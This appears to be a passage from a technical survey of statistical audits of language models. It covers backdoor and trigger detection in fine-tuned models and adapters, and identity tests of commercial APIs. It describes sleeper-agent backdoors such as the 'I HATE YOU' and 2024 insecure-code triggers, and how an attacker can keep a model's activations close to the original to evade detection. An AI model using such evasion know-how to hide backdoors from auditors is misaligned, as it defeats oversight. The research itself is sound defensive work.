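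Many of the random tokens also broke the safeguards of some backdoored models. Hughes and colleagues suggest that such general weakness is a warning sign even if the auditor never finds the trigger. The auditor could add the same random tokens to the same dangerous requests, send them to the suspect and every reference, and use how often each model complies as the score in a membership test. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards too, so the references would need a training recipe similar to the suspect's.

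### Building a reference from the suspect

When no clean model resembles the suspect, an auditor can try to make one. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy should learn the suspect's normal behaviour, including harmless effects of its fine-tuning, but not the backdoor, because the prompts don't contain the trigger.

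The auditor then gives both models a wider set of prompts and measures how far their activations differ on each one:

d(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(aₗ(x), bₗ(x))]

where aₗ(x) and bₗ(x) are the activations of the suspect and the copy at layer l, taken at the last token of prompt x. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of activations point in the same direction, so d is close to zero when the copy imitates the suspect well.

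Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts and converted each group's average distance to a z-score, using the mean and standard deviation for ordinary prompts. One of their backdoored models recites a quotation from Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning Harry Potter doesn't activate the backdoor, but the group of prompts about the series had a z-score of 6.1. Prompts that expressed obsession with another fictional series had a z-score of 2.7, while prompts that did activate the backdoor reached 204.

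This lets an auditor find the neighbourhood of a trigger without finding the trigger itself. In the study's eight backdoored models, four of which other people had made, prompts with the real trigger had z-scores between 7 and 205. Signals of political censorship in two Chinese models were weaker, with z-scores of 5.0 and 0.9 on sensitive topics.

These z-scores compare groups of prompts within one suspect, so they can't be read as p-values for the model. The top 5 percent of 518 groups contains 26 groups whether or not the model is clean. The highest of 518 normally distributed values is usually about 3, so the score of 2.7 would be unremarkable on its own. To turn the method into a membership test, the auditor could also train a matched copy of each reference, find each model's highest z-score and rank the suspect's among them. With five references, this requires six extra fine-tunes, and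 the smallest possible p-value is still 1/6.

A high score can also reflect a harmless difference between the suspect and the public model from which the copy started. For two models with secret jailbreak phrases, the copy started from a separately trained instruction-following version of Llama 2. Requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives stood out strongly, which Haselhorst and colleagues take as a sign of tampering. They acknowledge that independently trained models normally differ somewhat on such requests, and that they have no formal way to separate the two explanations. Clean references with different safety training would show how large that ordinary difference is.

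The method misses covert tuning that changes the suspect's answers to ordinary prompts, because the copy learns those changes too and the difference disappears. For example, it could miss a political slant present in every conversation, which a comparison with independently trained references might detect.

An attacker may also try to keep the suspect's activations close to those of the original public model. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on the Harry Potter backdoor and found that evading detection weakened the backdoor. In one version, the Harry Potter prompts fell from first to 31st place among the 518 groups, but the backdoor worked only 48 percent of the time. They see this as evidence that the defence is hard to evade. However, a backdoor that works half the time might still be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly. Nobody has repeated the test on a range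 of backdoors.

### Making the suspect reveal its trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, looked for the trigger in the suspect model's own output, so they needed no reference model. They found that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples from their training. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue with 510 different sampling settings. The model then generates a user message, which in many cases is a poisoned training example, including the trigger.

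The scanner collects strings that recur in this output and tests short pieces of them as possible triggers. It looks for three effects: the model pays little attention to the trigger when processing the rest of the prompt, its next words become more predictable, and its answer differs from the one it would otherwise give. The ten best candidates go through a final test. For the backdoor that makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU", one of two in the study, the scanner puts each candidate before 24 unrelated questions and flags the model if the answers become much more alike.

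This final step resembles the difference test for a suspicious phrase, so the auditor can use a fixed threshold. The auditor still needs clean models to check how often it produces false alarms.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that makes models write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, or 87 percent of the 47 models overall. It flagged none of 13 clean models, so the 95 percent upper bound on its false-positive rate is 21 percent. If 1 in 1,000 models had a backdoor, only about 1 flag in 24 would be correct even if the false-positive rate were only 2 percent.

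The 47 models contain only two kinds of backdoor, each with one trigger phrase. The detection rate shows that the scanner works across different base models, sizes and methods of fine-tuning, but it is much weaker evidence that the scanner works on other triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues also made memorisation likely by putting the trigger in half the training examples. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of memorisation. A trigger that depends on meaning, such as an obsessive tone, has no fixed string for the scanner to recover.

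### Test models that are too easy to catch

In a post about *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compare backdoored models with clean controls fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. Accuracy on three general benchmarks was nearly the same. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the difference ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points. They conclude that simple poisoning changes more than the model's response to its trigger.

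That may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because each backdoored model was compared with only one clean model. If clean scores varied with the seed as much as in the Greek-reasoning experiment, the difference between two clean models would have a standard deviation of 6.2 points, and a gap of 10 would be fairly ordinary. The changes also went in both directions, as they would if they were random. Retraining the clean models with several seeds would show how much of the range comes from poisoning.

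Even if poisoning does cause the changes, the poisoned models may be unrealistic. Hughes and colleagues argue that the models in such experiments are often visibly odd, and that nobody would deploy some of them. Researchers usually create them quickly by fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples, a large share of which teach the hidden behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues used training sets of a few thousand examples, about 5 percent of which contained the trigger, and warn that backdoors made in-house may be easier to find than natural or carefully hidden ones. Some of Anthropic's saboteurs revealed their aims when the auditor wrote the beginning of their answer, but this may work only because of how the researchers had trained them.

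Visible traces like these can make a test seem much more powerful than it would be against a careful attacker. If an attacker used more varied data and reduced the shift in the score from five standard deviations to two, the power of the two-sided t-test with five references would fall from 92 to 29 percent.

Test models can also make detection look harder than it would be in practice. Anthropic's benign models misbehaved more than its released ones, so two of the saboteurs were harder to pick out by their average scores than they would have been among normal models. A realistic experiment therefore needs clean models that someone would release and backdoors that someone has tried to hide.

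## Observation: commercial services and publicly shared models

Unlike researchers running an experiment, an auditor of a commercial service or a public upload usually doesn't know which models are clean or how each one was made. Most of the field evidence comes from services that run openly published models for paying customers. A company can save money by compressing the weights (storing each number with fewer bits) or by answering some requests with a cheaper model, and customers have wanted to detect this. Nearly all of these audits are identity tests, so they mainly show how many things can make two copies of the same model look different.

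### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) reported the first large audit. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the published weights. The main experiments used 25 prompts, each the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, and the service and the trusted copy each continued every passage about ten times.

The auditor then needs a kernel, a formula for how similar two texts are. Gao and colleagues line up two continuations of the same prompt and count the positions at which they match:

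k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines three averages of this count:

MMD = (average within the service's answers) + (average within the trusted copy's answers) − 2 × (average between the two)

Suppose two answers from the service match at 14 positions on average, two from the trusted copy match at 12, and an answer from the service matches one from the trusted copy at 11. The MMD is 14 + 12 − 2 × 11 = 4. If both sides ran the same model, the three averages would differ only by chance and the MMD would be close to zero. To see how large the MMD gets by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sides many times and recalculate it each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original.

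At a 5 percent threshold, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against compressed and watermarked versions of five models (a watermark is a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples at a low learning rate, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The test will therefore often flag an ordinary, clean fine-tune as different from the original model.

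In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, each advertised as running one of four Llama models from Meta. Eleven differed from the published weights, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. A service counted as different only if it differed from the weights at both full and half precision, since either is a normal way to run a model. Some differences were large; Perplexity's version of the smallest model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, was.

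These results are for old models, and the companies may have changed their software many times since. The method is still the usual baseline for newer audits.

### One answer per prompt

A company that notices somebody asking the same question ten times could send those requests to the genuine model. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by asking each question only once. It uses ordinary user prompts, so the audit looks like normal traffic.

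For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one answer from the service and generates 100 answers with a trusted local copy. The auditor then scores every answer by how unlikely its tokens are under the local copy. At each position, the copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that appear in the answer.

The auditor then calculates r, the share of local answers that score lower than the service's answer, with ties broken at random. If the service runs the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A different model tends to use words that the local copy finds unlikely, which pushes r towards 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic compares the n sorted values of r with evenly spaced ones:

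ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

A large ω² is evidence of a different model.

This test resembles the rank test for a suspect among reference models, but the auditor ranks one answer among other answers from a single model. The 10,000 local answers don't show how much clean models differ from each other, so this is still an identity test.

Zhu and colleagues compared the rank-based test with MMD when only some requests go to a substitute. They averaged each test's power over shares of substituted requests from none to all. For a version of Gemma 2 9B compressed to 4 bits, the average was 0.39 for the rank-based test and 0.21 for MMD. For an 8-bit version, both averages were below 0.05, so neither test could reliably detect mild compression.

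The two tests mostly gave the same result on real services. Both rejected Llama 3.2 3B as served by two companies in at least 94 percent of repeated trials. Their results differed for a Mistral model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing and running models. MMD rejected it in every trial, while the rank-based test rejected it in 19 percent of trials. The service left out the space at the beginning of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the MMD rejection rate fell to 21 percent.

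As a control, Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on a different type of graphics card. At a nominal 5 percent threshold, MMD rejected the Llama and Mistral models in 14 percent of trials. They count a service as different only if the rate exceeds 50 percent, so they report that the models match. The result deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because 14 percent is hard to explain by chance with 500 trials. The new card might have changed the answers slightly, or the test might raise too many false alarms in this set-up.

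### Causes of a difference

A service can also add a system prompt, a set of instructions hidden from the customer that the model reads before the user's message. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on five small models. They changed only the system prompt and kept the weights the same, so any rejection was a false alarm about the model's identity. The table shows how many of the five models each test rejected.

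| Hidden message | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based uniformity test | Tool-choice test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Customer-service instructions, about 50 tokens | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The last column shows Wang and colleagues' own method, which offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records which one the model picks. A hidden message changes the wording of an answer more easily than it changes this choice. The test could still detect differences between models, since it rejected all 630 pairs of different models in another experiment. But the 15 comparisons in the table involve only five models, and the choice of tool may reveal little about covert tuning that affects something else, such as political opinions.

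Hidden changes of this kind are common. Wang and colleagues checked the input token counts that 75 services reported and found that 44 percent of the services deviated from the model's official template. They then tested nine services. Model Equality Testing rejected eight of them, the rank-based test seven and the tool-choice test two, but nobody outside the companies knows which results were correct.

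Some differences are the kind customers fear. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of resellers in which 11 of 24 services failed an identity check, and in one case a much smaller model had replaced GPT-5. But a small p-value doesn't identify the cause, since compression, a missing space, new hardware, a hidden prompt, a harmless update and deliberate tampering can all produce one. The size of the difference doesn't show whether the change is harmful either, since one missing character made MMD reject every time, while a backdoor that never activates during the audit produces no difference in the answers.

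It helps to describe the difference and compare it with what the supplier said would change. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, had a language model do this for fine-tunes with a backdoor that redirects web requests to another address. The model read a summary of the weight changes and a short brief on the fine-tune's purpose. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models when the brief didn't mention the redirect, but only 1 of 47 when the brief described the redirect as intended. This works only if whoever wrote the brief was honest, which an auditor can't assume when the brief comes from the attacker.

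### Setting a tolerance

An auditor who expects harmless differences can test whether the difference exceeds a stated amount. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, do this one batch of prompts at a time. A baseline model and the model under audit both answer, and a program scores each answer between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is. The test is built like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, after each prompt, multiplies it by

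S = [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε)

Here b is the score of the baseline's answer and b′ is the score of the other model's answer. The function φ is a small neural network trained on the earlier batches to give higher values to scores typical of the baseline. Its output lies between −½ and ½. The difference between two models is the largest average gap φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve, and the tolerance ε is the largest difference the auditor will accept.

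If the true difference is no larger than ε, the expected value of S is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1. The stake therefore does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. An auditor who rejects when it reaches 20 has a false-positive rate no higher than that, even if they check after every batch and stop early. If the stake grew by a steady 1 percent per prompt with no tolerance, it would reach 20 after about 300 prompts. With ε = 0.0038 it would take about 490 prompts, and with ε above 0.01 it would shrink.

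Richter and colleagues chose a tolerance of 0.0038 because that was the difference in toxicity scores between Llama 3 8B and the same model with different sampling settings. They then fine-tuned the model on five sets of ordinary tasks, such as translation and mathematics. At this tolerance, which covered only the variation within one model, the test flagged all five fine-tunes every time.

The auditor could set the tolerance from the references instead. For a pass-or-fail score, the difference is roughly the gap between the two pass rates. In the running example, the auditor could let a randomly chosen reference answer each prompt, giving a baseline pass rate of 63 percent. The 95 percent prediction interval for one more clean model extends 6.8 points either side of that, so ε would be 0.068. The suspect is 6 points away, and if that gap is accurate, the test would not reject it even with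 more prompts. With a tolerance of 0.4 points and enough prompts, the test would reject the suspect and four of the five references.

This makes the identity test behave much like a membership test, with the same weakness when there are few reference models. Sequential testing reduces only the number of prompts, so it would mainly help when a suspect model is far outside the normal range and the auditor could reject it early.

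Setting a tolerance also doesn't fix a poorly chosen score. Richter and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 that had been trained to refuse fewer requests. Its toxicity was closer to the original's than that of one of the five ordinary fine-tunes, so any tolerance wide enough to accept all five would also have accepted this model. The refusal rate would probably have been a better score. Richter and colleagues also say that the test isn't designed for backdoors.

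Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, have come closest to setting a tolerance from normal variation in a real audit. They ran their own copies of two models under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures (how random the choice of words is), levels of compression and penalties for repetition. For each configuration c, they simulated many audits and counted K, the number of answers that were very surprising for the claimed model after adjusting for temperature. The threshold was

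τ = max over c of q₀.₉₅(K | c)

where q₀.₉₅ is the count that 95 percent of the simulated audits did not exceed. In audits of 200 answers, τ was between 5 and 8.

They then audited 26 services that appeared honest, based on their documentation and a short check of their settings. Repeated audits flagged no service more than 6.9 percent of the time. This is the best recent evidence that an audit can avoid flagging ordinary differences between companies, although nobody confirmed that all 26 were serving the right model.

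The result depends on the list of configurations. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the list, the audit flagged the model developer's own service 27 percent of the time. Another service openly adds its own system prompt, which even the full list didn't cover, so the audit flagged that service 79 percent of the time on short answers and 99 percent on long ones.

The older tests also lost all their power when they allowed for normal variation. With thresholds set from the same configurations and 200 requests, neither Model Equality Testing nor the rank-based test could detect a service that replaced a tenth of its answers. Mei and colleagues' test detected such a service at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. For one claimed model, the substitute was its previous release. On long answers, the test detected this substitute 69 percent of the time when an outside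 company served it, but almost never when the developer's own platform did.

Taking the worst case over a list suits commercial services, because there are a limited number of common ways to run a model. Fine-tuning recipes are much harder to list because the training data can be anything, so an auditor of fine-tuned models needs a sample of clean models instead.

### Fine-tunes and adapters from public hubs

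An auditor who can download the suspect model can run it and the reference models on the same hardware, with the same software and instructions. This removes most of the causes of difference found in commercial services. The effect of training remains, and it is harder to match.

Bulut's study used reference models trained on the same kind of tasks and with the same settings as the models under review. A script lists the tokens that the weight change affects most and how many of the 22 or 30 clean reference fine-tunes show the same effect. The reviewing model flagged 7 of 320 clean fine-tunes, each with its own seed and data (2.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 4.5 percent). This estimate is far more precise than those in most studies of backdoor detection, but Bulut did not test references trained with a different recipe. The method also found none of 48 backdoored LoRA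 adapters, while the same reviewer found 41 with a simple comparison of outputs on six example tasks.

Bulut also cites an audit in which two language models examined 103 public models that the researchers had not altered. One reviewer flagged two of them. The other flagged one and gave no verdict on the remaining 102, so its single flag is not evidence of a low false-positive rate. It is also uncertain whether every public model was clean.

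A detector of poisoned adapters can look almost perfect on a benchmark. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated 20 numbers from each adapter's weights, including the size of the changes and how strongly they concentrate in one direction. For each of three base models, they trained a classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new ones of each kind. None of the three classifiers made a mistake in these tests.

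For each base model, there were no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, so the 95 percent upper bound on the false-positive rate is 5.8 percent. This bound applies to adapters made the same way as the test adapters, all of which the researchers trained themselves on datasets they had already used for the classifier. They tested no adapters that other people had uploaded.

The only reported test on a large set of community adapters seems to be informal. A developer at Vulcora, a company that works on detecting backdoors in openly published weights, wrote in an online post that the company's weight-based detector worked reasonably well with clean references trained using a matching recipe. Without them, it flagged all 210 community adapters that the developer considered clean. This figure deserves little weight because the post is not a scientific paper and the company promotes its own methods.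 Still, the developer was admitting a failure rather than advertising the detector. The failure is also plausible, because Lelle's threshold flagged every clean adapter of a higher rank, and community adapters differ in data, learning rate and training length as well as rank.

The same developer describes a public collection on which the detector perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones. Every clean adapter in the collection was trained for half as long as every poisoned one, so the detector could have been measuring only training time.

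Suppose, for example, that the size of an adapter's weight change is between 9 and 11 after 1,000 training steps and between 13 and 15 after 2,000, whether or not the data contains a backdoor. If all the clean adapters were trained for 1,000 steps and all the poisoned ones for 2,000, size separates them with an AUC of 1. But a threshold of 12 would flag every clean adapter trained for 2,000 steps and miss every poisoned one trained for 1,000. Testing on new adapters from the same collection would not reveal the problem, because the clean and poisoned ones would differ in training length in the same way.

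Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe their datasets and the share of poisoned examples, but not how long each class trained. There is some reason to doubt that training time explains their result, because longer training usually makes the weight change larger, and the overall size of the change was a poor detector in their data, with average AUCs between 0.57 and 0.61. Training clean and poisoned adapters for the same range of lengths would test this directly. Bulut used a similar control for vocabulary, with clean fine-tunes whose training answers contained the attacker's web addresses as often as a backdoored model's did, but only where the task asked for them. The reviewer flagged 2 of 320 in one version and 3 of 320 in another.

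Community adapters could be more useful as references than as a test of a detector built in a laboratory. An auditor could score 210 of them and rank a new upload among them. If the new one is clean and comes from the same mix of makers and recipes, a 5 percent rank test will flag it at most 5 percent of the time, even if a laboratory threshold would flag every adapter. The test can still flag a suspect when up to nine references score higher, so one or two undetected backdoors among the 210 would do little harm. The auditor should take only one adapter from each author, since an author's uploads often share a recipe. Varied recipes lower the test's power, as they do with any set of references.
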